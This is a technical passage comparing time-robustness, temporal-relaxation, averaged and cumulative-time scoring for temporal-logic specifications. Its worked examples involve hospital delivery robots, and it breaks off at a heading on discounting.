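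Pries, Verhagen and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization*, build the margin into the time limits. If a robot has to act between minutes 10 and 20, a margin of 3 minutes tightens the window to minutes 13 to 17. If a condition has to last for some period, the planner can instead extend that period. The method alternates between smoothing the path and choosing which regions and windows to use, and they report that it is 4.7 times faster on average than the state of the art. This kind of margin is the time between the planned action and the edge of the window, which is closer to what people usually mean by having time to spare.

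The 2021 method and both later planners look for plans with positive time robustness, which they use as a safety margin for a plan that should succeed. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well negative values describe a failure.

### Does it measure lateness?

Forward time robustness accurately measures how late a single delivery is when it misses a simple deadline. In that case, however, it provides no more information than tardiness, which is easier to compute and explain. It would be more useful if it gave equally clear numbers for near misses, punctual deliveries and rules with several parts, but all three present difficulties.

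When a robot records its state in steps, the score may not distinguish a met deadline from a narrowly missed one. For the formula F[5,10] p, if p is true only at step 10, the robot meets the deadline at the last possible step and its forward score is 0. If p first becomes true at step 11, the robot misses the deadline by one step, and its score is also 0. An optimiser that uses only the score treats the two as equally good. A monitor can distinguish them by reporting the verdict with the score. For missed deadlines of this kind, the tardiness in steps is the absolute value of the score plus one.

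For punctual deliveries, a longer stay raises the forward score and an earlier arrival doesn't. One of the test formulas in Rodionova and colleagues (2021) requires a condition to hold at some moment in the first 20 steps of a 50-step planning horizon. The best plan scores 49, which is the length of a stay that lasts almost the entire plan, since the time left before the deadline can't exceed 20 steps. On a ward, a robot that arrives at minute 29 and stays for half an hour would score 30, while one that arrives at minute 1, hands over the dose and leaves at minute 3 would score 2.

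The backward score only partly solves this. It is also 2 for the quick robot, because it measures only how long the robot has been at the bedside, and this robot never stays more than two minutes. Its synchronous backward score is 29, the true margin before the deadline. The combined score is 5, −7 and −7 for runs A, B and C. These values equal lateness with the sign reversed, but only because run A's ten-minute stay is twice its five minutes of slack. If the robot in run A had left at minute 31 instead of 35, the combined score would have dropped to 3, even though the patient would have got the dose at the same time.

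The score for a rule that covers a whole shift can fail to show how late a delivery was. The rule G(request → F[0,30] p) means that at every moment there is either no request or a delivery within 30 minutes. Suppose "request" is true only at the instant when a patient presses a button. In run B, "delivery within 30 minutes" scores −7 at that instant. But "no request" scores 0 because the request lasts no time, and "or" takes the larger number. The broken rule therefore scores 0, as it would if the robot never came. An engineer can recover the −7 by keeping "request" true until the robot delivers.

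Several of these difficulties arise because the score treats a delivery as a stretch of time. *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) defines a version for logs of timestamped events. (Metric interval temporal logic is closely related to STL and describes events that either happen or don't.) For a deadline of the form F[0,b], an event's score is the deadline minus the time of the event. If we log only the request and the first delivery, run A scores 5, runs B and C score −7, and run D scores −∞ because its log contains no delivery.

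For every run that has a delivery, this score is the lateness with its sign reversed, and it no longer depends on how long the robot stays. The momentary request isn't a problem either, because an event in the log counts as fully present. In the F[5,10] example, success at step 10 scores 0 and failure at step 11 scores −1. Silvetti and colleagues also prove that if the timestamps change by a total of s minutes, the score changes by at most s.

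When a window also has an earliest time, their score is the distance to the nearer edge. In their example, a blood pressure reading is due between 10 and 20 minutes after an injection. Readings at minute 8 and minute 22 would both score −2, although the first is too early and the second too late. For a single momentary reading, the signal-based scores can differ between these cases. The late reading has a forward score of −2 and a backward score of −∞, while the early reading has a forward score of −∞ and a backward score of −2.

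None of these versions removes masking, in which the worst part of a formula sets the whole score and hides the rest. Suppose a robot has to bring one patient a dose by minute 30 and another patient a blanket by minute 60. On Monday it brings the dose at minute 37 and the blanket at minute 50. On Tuesday the dose again comes at minute 37, but the blanket comes at minute 67. The formula joins the two tasks with "and", which takes the smaller of their scores, so both days score −7, although total tardiness is 7 minutes on Monday and 14 on Tuesday. Once the dose is seven minutes late, a robot that maximises this score gains nothing by bringing the blanket before minute 67.

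Masking also affects missions that succeed. In the surveillance study, the overall score of 14 came from the visits to the target region, so the larger margins of the charging conditions did not appear in it. In the drone study, Rodionova and colleagues had to take the speed limit out of the formula and impose it separately. A rule that must hold until the last step can't score more than 0, because no steps remain to count, so including it would have reduced every successful plan's score to 0.

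Averaging the scores or measuring how far each deadline would have had to move would show a difference between Monday and Tuesday. The simplest solution for a ward is to keep a separate number for each patient, since another patient's equally late dose does not help the patient waiting for a blanket.

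## Relaxing a deadline: the smallest extension that would have been met

Time robustness measures how far events can shift while the formula stays fixed. Temporal relaxation instead keeps the events fixed and measures the smallest change to the formula's time limits that would let the run satisfy it. Run B breaks F[0,30] p but satisfies F[0,37] p, and it would have missed any deadline before minute 37, so its relaxation is seven minutes.

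For one simple deadline, the smallest extension that would have been met is the same as the lateness. It is more useful when a formula has several time limits, because each limit gets its own number and one badly missed deadline doesn't have to hide the results for the others. Comparing whole missions requires combining those numbers, though, and different ways of combining them can reverse the ranking of two runs.

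A relaxed formula describes what happened, but satisfying it does not excuse missing the original deadline. Run B satisfies F[0,37] p but violates F[0,30] p. Under the clinical-pathway proposal, for example, a robot could report that it needed seven more minutes, but it could not change the deadline in its own instructions from 30 minutes to 37.

### Time window temporal logic

Vasile, Aksaray and Belta (2016), in *Time Window Temporal Logic*, designed a language that makes deadlines easy to find and move. It treats a run as one reading per time step, and three of its operators matter here:

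- **Hold.** H^d p means that p stays true for d time units, which takes d + 1 readings in a row.
- **Within.** [φ]^[a,b] means that φ starts no earlier than a and finishes no later than b.
- **Concatenation.** φ · ψ means that the robot completes φ and then begins ψ at the next step.

To relax a formula, we replace the b in every "within" with b + τ, where each window has its own τ. The start of each window stays fixed. A negative τ makes the deadline stricter, which is allowed if the window still has room for the task. For a recorded run, the smallest τ that works is the task's finishing time, measured from when the window's clock started, minus b.

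If the task is only to arrive, τ equals lateness. If the task includes a stay, we have to know whether the window limits the arrival or the end of the stay. In this language it limits the end. A ten-minute stay that begins within 30 minutes is therefore [H^10 p]^[0,40], not [H^10 p]^[0,30]. Here is the smallest τ for each hospital run, with one reading per minute:

| Run | Arrive by minute 30: [p]^[0,30] | Finish the stay by minute 40: [H^10 p]^[0,40] | Finish the stay by minute 30: [H^10 p]^[0,30] |
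|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | none | none |
| C | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| D | none | none | none |

An engineer who used the last formula by mistake would report that the punctual run A was five minutes late.

Vasile and colleagues consider their convention an advantage because the number in the formula is the actual deadline. They write "stay at A for 4 time steps within the time window [0,10]" as [H^4 A]^[0,10]. In STL the same rule is F[0,6] G[0,4] A, where the writer has to subtract the 4-step stay from the deadline of 10 to get 6.

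The convention can still surprise people. Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile (2021), in *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications*, give a self-driving car the task of staying at a place for 2 time units within 6, when the trip alone takes 7. The car arrives one step after the deadline, but τ is 3 because the stay ends at step 9. (To finish by step 6, the car had to arrive by step 4, so it was three steps late in that sense.)

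Concatenation also affects what counts as late, because each window starts only when the previous task is finished. Suppose a robot must bring a dose within 30 minutes and then a blanket within another 30. Moving from one task to the next takes a step, so the blanket is due by minute 61. The robot brings the dose at minute 37, which gives a τ of 7. It brings the blanket at minute 67, 29 minutes into the blanket's own window, which gives a τ of −1. The blanket therefore counts as early, although its patient waited six minutes longer than the schedule allowed. These τ values are good for finding which part of a trip caused a delay, but they are a poor record of how long each patient waited.

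### One automaton for every deadline

Vasile and colleagues use a finite automaton to find the smallest τ without trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. A finite automaton is a diagram of states where each new reading determines the next state. For H^2 p, the diagram is a row of four states, and each reading with p true moves one state along. When this task is inside a "within", a reading with p false sends the automaton back to the start of the row.

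An ordinary automaton for [H^2 p]^[0,10] also has to track how many attempts still fit before step 10, so a later deadline needs a larger automaton. Vasile and colleagues leave the deadline out and allow unlimited attempts, so moving a deadline from step 30 to step 300 doesn't make their automaton larger. It accepts any run that eventually completes the task, and those are exactly the runs that satisfy some relaxed version of the formula. A separate counter records how many steps each window took, and the program subtracts the deadline b at the end.

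To plan a route, the program combines the automaton with a map of the robot's possible moves and searches for the path with the smallest relaxation. In one example, a robot must complete a short stay at A within 6 steps, then one at B within 3 or at C within 4, then one at D within 6. The best plan goes through A, C and D, with τ values of −2, −2 and −3, so it finishes every task at least two steps early. Minimising τ therefore builds in slack even when no deadline is at risk. Staying longer than needed improves forward time robustness but not τ.

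The same automaton can help to choose deadlines. Vasile and colleagues take recorded runs labelled as good or bad, calculate the tightest deadlines that each run would have met, and pick the deadlines that misclassify the fewest runs. In their small example, the tightest deadlines for two successive tasks were 2 and 3 in both good runs, 3 and 2 in one bad run, and 2 and 4 in the other. The procedure chose 2 and 3, which classifies all four runs correctly, but it sets each deadline separately and could do worse on harder data. A hospital could try this on past deliveries that nurses had marked as acceptable or too late, so that the deadline reflects the nurses' judgement.

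Vasile and colleagues give a planning problem an infinite cost if no plan completes the mission, but their procedure for scoring recorded runs returns −∞ for a window whose task never finished. Sorting the hospital runs by that score would put run D, which never finished, ahead of the earliest delivery, so a monitor has to check for completion first.

### The largest delay or the total

Vasile and colleagues score a mission by its largest τ, while Kamale and colleagues use the sum of its τs. We reuse the two patients from the discussion of masking and add a Wednesday. A dose is due by minute 30 and a blanket by minute 60, and both clocks start at minute 0.

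| Day | Dose arrives | Blanket arrives | τ for each | Largest τ | Sum of τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | minute 37 | minute 50 | 7 and −10 | 7 | −3 |
| Tuesday | minute 37 | minute 67 | 7 and 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Wednesday | minute 35 | minute 65 | 5 and 5 | 5 | 10 |

Wednesday is the best day by the largest τ, but Monday is the best by the sum. The largest τ also has the masking problem, since Monday and Tuesday tie. The sum separates them, but Monday's total is negative because the early blanket cancels out the late dose, as happened with mean lateness. Counting negative values as zero fixes this, but the two measures still disagree about the best day, because Monday's sum is then 7 and Wednesday's is still 10.

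Choosing between them means deciding whether it is worse for one patient to wait seven minutes or for two patients to wait five minutes each. I doubt a hospital would decide the same way for late doses as for late blankets.

Kamale and colleagues minimise the sum with an ordinary shortest-path search in which every step counts as 1. This is correct for a chain of tasks, because the sum is the finishing time minus a constant. In the dose-then-blanket chain, the sum is 67 − 61 = 6. But the deadlines then affect only the score the search reports, not which plan it picks.

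When windows run side by side, the shortest path does not reliably give the smallest total extension. A plan that brings the dose at minute 37 and the blanket at minute 67 is as long as one that brings the dose at minute 60 and the blanket at minute 67, but the first needs extensions totalling 14 minutes and the second needs 37.

Peterson, Buyukkocak and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Safe Reactive Planning under TWTL Specifications*, use both rules for a group of robots in a shared space. They take each robot's largest τ and try to minimize the total across the group. Finding the best joint plan takes too much computation for a large group, so each robot makes its own plan and gives way to nearby robots that have less distance left to complete their missions.

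Peterson and colleagues show that every robot finishes after a finite delay if the space is sufficiently connected. This rules out deadlock, where robots block one another forever, but a finite delay can still be very long. The priority rule also does not depend on how late each robot already is or what it is carrying.

### A relaxation score for STL

When a robot can't meet an STL specification, engineers usually relax the requirement on space, for instance by accepting a value of 4.7 instead of the required 5. Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022), in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, point out that this doesn't help when a robot has to handle an object in a fixed place, just as a dose left three metres from the bed doesn't help the patient. They keep the spatial requirement and relax the time limits instead.

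F and G need opposite changes. A robot can satisfy F[a,b] p more easily if the window is wider, and G[a,b] p more easily if the window is shorter:

- F[a,b] p becomes F[a − τ₁, b + τ₂] p.
- G[a,b] p becomes G[a + τ₁, b − τ₂] p.

The score compares these changes with an allowance. Let |I| be the number of steps in the original window, counting both ends, so that [0,30] has 31. The user chooses a tolerance γ, which can be different for F and for G. The scores are then:

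- for F, max(τ₁, τ₂) / (γ · |I|), if neither change exceeds γ · |I|
- for G, (τ₁ + τ₂) / (γ · |I|), if neither change exceeds half of γ · |I|
- 1 in all other cases.

An F window only has to grow at one end, so its τ is the distance from the window to the nearest moment when p is true. For longer formulas, "and" takes the average of its parts' τ values, and "or" takes the smaller one. An F around another temporal formula takes the minimum τ over its window, and a G takes the maximum.

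With γ = 1, run A scores 0, runs B and C score 7/31 (about 0.23) and run D scores 1. Run D now has a finite score that doesn't depend on the length of the shift, but a dose 31 minutes late also scores 1. The same seven-minute delay on a window of [0,5], which has six steps, exceeds the allowance and counts as total failure.

The averages also differ across the three days in the table above, at 0.11 for Monday, 0.12 for Wednesday and 0.17 for Tuesday. Buyukkocak and Aksaray considered averaging time robustness instead, but its negative values can become more negative as the mission gets longer. If a robot leaves a region for good, a longer mission makes its average worse even though the robot behaved the same way.

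A score of 0 guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. The definition alone doesn't guarantee the reverse, because a run that satisfies the formula also satisfies looser windows, where τ isn't zero. If we always take the smallest change that works, a satisfying run always scores 0. The score also distinguishes a narrow miss from a success. In the earlier F[5,10] example, where forward time robustness was 0 for both runs, success at step 10 scores 0 and failure at step 11 scores 1/6.

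The score for G works well when a robot misses a few steps at the start or end of the required interval. In Buyukkocak and Aksaray's example, a signal has to stay above a threshold from step 15 to step 60. One signal misses the last nine steps, and another misses the first nine and the last nine. Both have the same time robustness, but their relaxation scores are 9/46 and 18/46.

Larger gaps can give strange results. Suppose a robot has to watch a patient from minute 30 to minute 60, with γ = 1. Neither end of the window can move by more than 15 steps, so the shortened window always includes minute 45.

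| When the robot is with the patient | Score |
|---|---|
| minute 37 to minute 60 | 7/31 |
| minute 45 only | 30/31 |
| minute 46 to minute 60 | 1 |
| the whole time except minute 45 | 1 |
| never | 1 |

A robot that steps aside for a single minute gets the same score as one that never comes, if it picks the wrong minute.

Nested formulas cause a related problem because the metric relaxes only the innermost operator. In F[0,30] G[0,10] p, it relaxes the length of the stay but not the 30-minute limit on when the stay begins. Run C stays the full ten minutes but starts seven minutes late. The latest stay that counts lasts from minute 30 to minute 40, and run C misses seven of the eleven readings in that window, including the middle one, so it scores 1. Time window temporal logic gives the same run a τ of 7, which describes what happened much better.

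The metric also doesn't cover formulas that combine a bare predicate with a temporal operator. The standing rule G(request → F[0,30] p) has this form, so a ward would have to score each request separately.

### Planning when the robot can't meet every deadline

Buyukkocak and Aksaray tested the metric on a simulated robot with limited acceleration. The robot has to visit region A between steps 32 and 42, stay in region C from step 47 to 67, and visit region B between steps 77 and 87, but it can't do all three on time.

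They used mixed-integer programming to find the plan with the smallest relaxation score. They then used Rodionova and colleagues' method to find the plans with the highest forward and backward time robustness.

| The plan optimises | Visit to A (32–42) | Stay in C (47–67) | Visit to B (77–87) | Relaxation score | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal relaxation | step 28 | 53–67 | step 89 | 0.277 | 39.2 s |
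| Forward time robustness | on time | 59–65 | step 95 | 0.465 | 1118.6 s |
| Backward time robustness | step 21 | 50–62 | on time | 0.461 | 632.9 s |

The 0.277 is the average of 4/11 for A, 6/21 for C and 2/11 for B. The plan that minimises this score also misses the fewest steps in total, with its windows moving by 12 steps, compared with 22 and 19 for the other plans. The time-robustness plans miss more steps than necessary because of masking, which means that reducing the smaller violations does not improve the score the solver optimises.

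The relaxation problem was also about 16 to 29 times faster to solve. Its counters cover only each window and its allowance, while time robustness needs counters for the whole mission. These timings come from one scenario on one laptop, so the ratio may differ elsewhere.

In their other test, a robot's position x has to stay at 5 or above from step 15 to step 25, then reach −5 or below between steps 35 and 45, and return to 5 or above between steps 75 and 85. The plan with the highest time robustness fails all three tasks because it does each of them late. A task that the robot never completes has an extremely low time robustness, so the solver delays tasks by any amount necessary to avoid leaving one out, and the delay to the first task makes the others late too.

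The relaxation plan omits the first task and completes the other two within their original windows. Its score is 0.33 because it omits one of the three tasks. Computing the plan took 2.3 seconds, compared with 59.8 seconds for time robustness.

Buyukkocak and Aksaray prove that if the robot could complete at least one of the tasks by itself, the plan will complete at least one, possibly outside that task's original window. The theorem does not determine which one.

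### Value judgements in the score

The tolerance γ sets how late a task must be to count as badly as one that is never done. Run B, which was seven minutes late, scores 0.11 with γ = 2, 0.23 with γ = 1, and 1 with γ = 0.2. When the task involves a dose of medicine, choosing γ is a medical decision.

The tolerance also affects what the robot does after a long delay. With γ = 1, a dose that arrives at minute 61 scores the same as no dose, so bringing it doesn't improve the plan's score, even though the patient may still need it. The paper uses one tolerance for every F task and another for every G task, but a ward would want different limits for a vitamin and a seizure drug.

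Dividing by the length of the window makes a delay count more when the window is short. This is often sensible, because people tend to give urgent tasks short windows. But the length also depends on when the window opens. If a nurse adds that the dose must not come before minute 20, the window shrinks from 31 steps to 11, and run B's score rises from 0.23 to 0.64, even though the deadline, the delivery time and the patient's wait are unchanged.

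The score also treats early and late as equally bad. With a window from minute 20 to minute 30, a dose at minute 13 gets the same score as one at minute 37. Time window temporal logic doesn't treat them alike because it moves only the deadline, so a robot that comes too early has to wait or come back.

Averaging removes masking but lets a long list of tasks dilute a serious failure. A robot that completes nine chores on time and never brings the dose scores 0.1. A robot whose only task is the dose, and which brings it seven minutes late, scores 0.23. A hospital that compared robots by this score would prefer the first one. (The formal rule averages two parts at a time, so with three tasks the result can depend on where the brackets go. The published examples give all the tasks equal weight.)

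Allowing the planner to drop a task is the most consequential choice, because a dropped task adds at most one point before averaging. Suppose a robot has to bring a dose within 30 minutes and three blankets within 60. If it fetches the dose, the dose will be 20 minutes late and each blanket 13 minutes late, and the average is 0.32. If it skips the dose, all the blankets are on time and the average is 0.25, so the planner skips the dose. Most nurses would accept three late blankets to get the patient their medicine, but the metric does not account for the dose mattering more.

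Kamale and colleagues let the user set these penalties. In their examples, the penalty is 10 for skipping a place and between 5 and 14 for going to a substitute, depending on the substitute. They also combine the penalty for changing tasks with the penalty for delay, using a number λ between 0 and 1. A higher λ puts more weight on doing the original task.

In one example, the car has to stay at a place for three steps and finish within five, which is impossible. If λ is below 0.25, the best plan is to go to a substitute and finish on time. Between 0.25 and 0.33, the car goes to another substitute and finishes three steps late. Above 0.33, it goes to the place the user asked for and finishes seven steps late. So a small change in λ can change where the car goes and how late it finishes.

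## Scores for sooner, longer and total time

Buyukkocak and Aksaray's relaxation score is 0 for every delivery that meets the deadline, so a dose at minute 5 scores the same as a dose at minute 29. Most nurses would prefer the first. Some scores can reflect this preference because they add up what happens over a period of time instead of using only its best or worst moment. They add up different things, so an early arrival raises some of them and a long stay raises others, and they can rank the same robots differently.

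### Averaged STL

*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) adds averaged versions of F and G to STL. One of its examples is an airbag that has to operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. F[0,10] is true whether the airbag takes 1 millisecond or 9.99, although the faster airbag is better.

For the averaged F over a window [a,b], let m(τ) be the best value that p has reached between a and τ. We draw m as a curve across the window and divide the area between the curve and zero by the length of the window. The area above zero gives a positive score and the area below zero gives a negative one:

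- Positive score: (1/(b − a)) ∫ max(0, m(τ)) dτ, from a to b
- Negative score: (1/(b − a)) ∫ min(0, m(τ)) dτ, from a to b

If p counts as 1 when true and −1 when false, the curve is −1 until p first becomes true and 1 from then on. An airbag that operates after t milliseconds scores (10 − t)/10 and −t/10. The fast airbag gets 0.9 and −0.1, and the slow one gets 0.001 and −0.999.

On the ward, the averaged version of F[0,30] p gives a robot a positive score of 0.83 if it arrives at minute 5 and 0.03 if it arrives at minute 29. Run A, which arrives at minute 25, has a positive score of 1/6 and a negative score of −5/6. The size of the negative score is the share of the window that the patient spent waiting, so Run A has one even though it met the deadline.

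In ordinary STL, a formula can't have a positive score and a negative score at once. Akazaki and Hasuo keep separate positive and negative scores because good and bad stretches would cancel in a single signed average, making the score unsound. Suppose a robot has to stay for ten minutes and leaves after eight. Its signed average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is positive even though the robot broke the rule. Separate scores of 0.8 and −0.2 still show the missing two minutes.

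But the positive score of 0.8 doesn't show that the robot completed the stay either. Akazaki and Hasuo therefore keep an ordinary G for the required part of a stay and use the averaged G only for the part after it. They prove that if a formula refined in this way has a positive score, the original formula is true, provided the refined part isn't under a "not".

### A deadline with an extension

Akazaki and Hasuo describe three common requirements that the averaged operators can express:

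- **The sooner the better.** This is the averaged F on its own, as with the airbag.
- **A deadline with an extension.** The formula is "F[0,T] p, or averaged F[T,T+δ] p". Any arrival by T gets full marks, and arrivals during the extension get less the later they are.
- **Preferably for longer.** The formula is "G[0,T] p, and averaged G[T,T+δ] p". Their example is a gearbox that must stay in first gear for 50 milliseconds after shifting into it, and preferably longer, because frequent shifts wear out the gears.

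Only the extension pattern gives different scores to different late deliveries. If the ward allows 15 extra minutes, the formula is "F[0,30] p, or averaged F[30,45] p". In run B the robot arrives at minute 37, when 7 minutes of the extension have passed and 8 remain. The averaged part scores 8/15 and −7/15, and the ordinary part scores 0 and −1. "Or" takes the larger number from each pair, so the whole formula scores 8/15 and −7/15.

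| Run | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 8/15 | −7/15 |
| D | 0 | −1 |

So a late delivery earns both partial credit and partial blame. When p is simply true or false, the two scores always differ by exactly 1, so the second adds no information. The negative score is the lateness divided by the length of the extension. The positive score is the plateau from the discussion of time-value functions, and with a 60-minute extension run B gets the same 0.88 as before.

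The length of the extension matters as much here as the tolerance γ did for temporal relaxation. With a five-minute extension, run B scores 0 and −1, the same as a robot that never arrives. A robot that arrives exactly at the end of the extension gets those scores too.

When p measures distance, the two scores can rank runs in opposite orders. Suppose the robot in run B covers its last 40 metres at a steady speed between minutes 30 and 37. With the half-metre rule, its positive score is about 0.27 and its negative score is about −9.1. The robot in run D, stuck one metre from the bed, scores 0 and −0.5. Run B is better by the positive score but much worse by the negative one, because the negative score still depends on how far away the robot was while it was late. An engineer who wants to measure lateness should use the yes-or-no version of p.

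"Preferably for longer" can give a robot the lowest scores even when it meets the requirement. Suppose a nurse needs the robot from minute 30 to minute 35 and would like it to stay until minute 45. A robot that stays until minute 42 scores 0.7 and −0.3. A robot that leaves just after minute 35 has done everything the nurse required, but it scores 0 and −1, the same as a robot that never turned up. A ward that used this pattern would also have to report the ordinary verdict on whether the robot met the requirement.

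### What the averaging was for

Akazaki and Hasuo designed the scores for falsification, the search for an input that makes a simulated system break a rule. The search program picks an input, runs the simulation, computes the score and stops if the score is zero or less. Otherwise it tries another input in search of a lower score. They ran six such searches on a model of an automatic transmission, with the throttle and brake as inputs and at most 1,000 attempts per trial. The table gives the number of successful trials in the hardest version of each.

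| What the search had to make happen | T | Plain STL | Averaged STL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed stays below 2,000 rpm for T seconds | 40 | 32 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Engine speed stays between 3,500 and 4,500 rpm for T seconds | 10 | 45 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| The car reaches fourth gear within T seconds | 4 | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| The car never stays in third gear for T seconds | 1 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
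| A gear lasts less than T seconds after a shift | 0.8 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| The car exceeds 85 km/h within T seconds at low engine speed | 10 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The fourth-gear search shows why averaging helps. The program searches for an input that breaks the rule "no fourth gear in the first 4 seconds". Because the car is either in fourth gear or not, every failed attempt gets the same plain score, which gives the program no way to rank them. The refined rule adds "and preferably not until second 10". An input that reaches fourth gear at second 9 then scores 0.83, and one that reaches it at second 7 scores 0.5. The lower score shows that the second input is closer to breaking the original rule.

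Averaging didn't help everywhere. In the easiest version of the short-gear search, both methods always succeeded, but the one with averaging needed a mean of 43 attempts, compared with 27 without it. Akazaki and Hasuo see no big difference in the time per attempt, though in their results each attempt took about 50% longer with averaging in the hardest versions of the third-gear and short-gear searches. These experiments are good evidence that the score can guide a search, but they don't test whether a drop from 0.83 to 0.5 matches anything a driver or a patient would care about.

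### Averaging over the whole window

In averaged STL, nothing that happens after the robot first arrives affects the averaged F. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, average the condition itself over the whole window, which gives a different result. Their aim was to remove masking and what they call locality, where the value at a single moment fixes the score. They scale all values to lie between −1 and 1 and use these rules:

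- If p is true at some moment in the window, F scores the average of p's positive values, with the rest counted as zero.
- If p is false at some moment in the window, G scores the average of p's negative values, with the rest counted as zero.
- If G holds throughout, or F fails throughout, the score comes from a geometric mean, which is more sensitive to unevenness.

"And" is scored like G, and "or" like F. For instance, two satisfied tasks that score 0.1 and 0.9 have a joint score of √(1.1 × 1.9) − 1, or about 0.45, while two that both score 0.5 have a joint score of 0.5. The score is sound, and it is smooth except where a condition is on the edge of being met, so a planner can improve it by following its slope. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that this is hard with averaged STL because it still uses maxima and minima.

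We again count p as 1 or −1. A robot that reaches the bed at minute 1, hands over the dose and leaves at minute 3 scores 2/30 on F[0,30] p, because it was there for 2 of the 30 minutes. Run A scores 5/30. Averaged STL ranks the two runs the other way round, at 29/30 and 5/30. Runs B, C and D all score −1 because the robot is never at the bedside during the first 30 minutes. The total-time score is a poor fit for a delivery deadline, whether or not the robot meets it.

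This score works much better for a stay. Suppose a robot has to watch a patient from minute 30 to minute 60. It scores −7/30 if it comes seven minutes late, −1/30 if it steps away for one minute, and −1 if it never comes. Under the relaxation score, one badly timed minute of absence counted as total failure. With this score, it doesn't matter which minute the robot misses, which is right unless some minutes matter more than others.

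Masking also partly disappears. On Monday the dose was late and the blanket was on time, and on Tuesday both were late. The joint score is −0.5 for Monday and −1 for Tuesday. But these scores would be the same if every late item had arrived hours later, because they depend only on the number of missed deadlines.

### How late, how long and how much in total

When a robot comes and goes, we can measure at least three different amounts of time. We add a run E, in which the robot is present from minute 37 to 42, from 45 to 50 and from 55 to 60.

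| Run | Lateness | Longest unbroken stay in the first hour | Total time at the bedside in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 23 | 23 |
| D | no value | 0 | 0 |
| E | 7 | 5 | 15 |

Run A scores better than run E on lateness and longest stay, but worse on total time. The most relevant score depends on the job. Lateness matters most for handing over a dose. Steadying a patient during a procedure requires an unbroken stay, so the longest stay matters there. Total time suits an hour of walking practice, which can include pauses.

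Total time is hard to express in STL. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator for it. The formula C^τ[a,b] p means that p holds for at least τ time units in total between a and b, with or without breaks. With one reading per minute from minute 0 to minute 59, runs C and E meet a requirement of 15 minutes in total, but only C meets a requirement of 15 unbroken minutes.

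In discrete time, ordinary STL can express such a rule if we allow windows of a single moment and list every possible set of 15 minutes with "or" between them, although Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that it cannot. An hour contains about 53 trillion such sets, so the new operator is still useful.

A rule about unbroken time would miss some violations of a limit on total time. An artificial pancreas gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, and one of the rules in the paper is that blood glucose should be above 180 mg/dL for no more than a quarter of the day, or 360 minutes. In one simulated day it was above that level for 170, 130 and 80 minutes, a total of 380, though each episode was less than half the limit. The monitor detected the violation at about 20:55, before the day ended, because nothing later could reduce the total. The same operator can also express an electrical standard's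 limits on how long voltage may exceed various levels within any one-minute window.

The score that comes with this operator does not say how many minutes were missing. It is the τ-th largest value of p's own score in the window. In the paper's worked example, a condition has to hold at four moments, and its margins are 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4. The fourth largest is 3, so any change smaller than 3 leaves the verdict alone. (The paper prints 4, which doesn't fit its own definition.)

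With the half-metre rule, this has the same problem as space robustness. A robot that spends 14 of the required 15 minutes at the bed and the rest of the hour 40 metres away scores −39.5, while one that waits a metre from the bed for the whole hour scores −0.5, although it was never at the bedside. The ward would do better to subtract the actual total time from the required total, which gives a shortfall of 1 minute for the first robot and 15 minutes for the second.

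### Time to recover and time the recovery lasts

Since lateness and length of stay are different things, one option is to report both. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this for systems that break a rule and then recover, such as a car that drifts out of its lane. They want the system to recover within time α and then to keep to the rule for at least time β. In STL this is

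(not φ) U[0,α] G[0,β) φ,

and the score is a pair:

(α − time taken to recover, time the recovery lasts − β).

For a delivery, we can treat the robot's absence as the violation and its arrival as the recovery. In this example, α is 30 minutes, β is 10 minutes, time is continuous, and the log ends after an eight-hour shift.

| Run | Recovery | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | −7 | −5 |
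| C | −7 | 433 |
| D | −450 | −10 |
| E | −7 | −5 |

The first number is lateness with the sign reversed, whether the run is punctual or late. The second number finally separates B from C. Run E gets the same pair as B because the score counts only the first recovery and ignores E's later visits.

Chen, Lin and colleagues keep the two numbers separate because they don't want to assume which matters more. If one recovery scores (2, 5) and another scores (3, 3), neither is better on both counts, so when evaluating a formula requires a choice between them, they keep both pairs. They make one exception. They rank (1, 1) above (−2, 3) because (1, 1) meets both requirements and (−2, 3) misses the first. To apply this rule, they add the signs of the two numbers in each pair and compare the numbers themselves only if the sums are equal. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical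 Systems* (2022) uses the same ordering to compare control strategies, since a planner has to determine which of two plans is better.

This ranks the hospital runs with A first, then C, then B and E tied, then D. Most nurses would probably agree with that order, and nobody had to choose a weight. But counting signs first can also give a very odd ranking. A robot that comes one minute late and stays nine minutes scores (−1, −1). A robot that comes 400 minutes late and stays half an hour scores (−400, 20). The second ranks higher because it fails only one requirement, even though it is much later.

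The score is also easy to misread when φ includes a deadline, because the recovery time is that of the whole formula. In a simulated parcel delivery, a drone had to begin a three-second hover at the drop-off point within 65 seconds, and α and β were both 4 seconds. The score was (−0.2, 65.05). Here φ was the whole deadline formula, which first became true when evaluated 4.2 seconds into the flight, so the hover began 4.2 seconds after the deadline. The −0.2 is the 4-second tolerance minus that delay, not the lateness of the delivery. In the same way, F[0,30] p takes seven minutes to "recover" in run B.

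### Discounting

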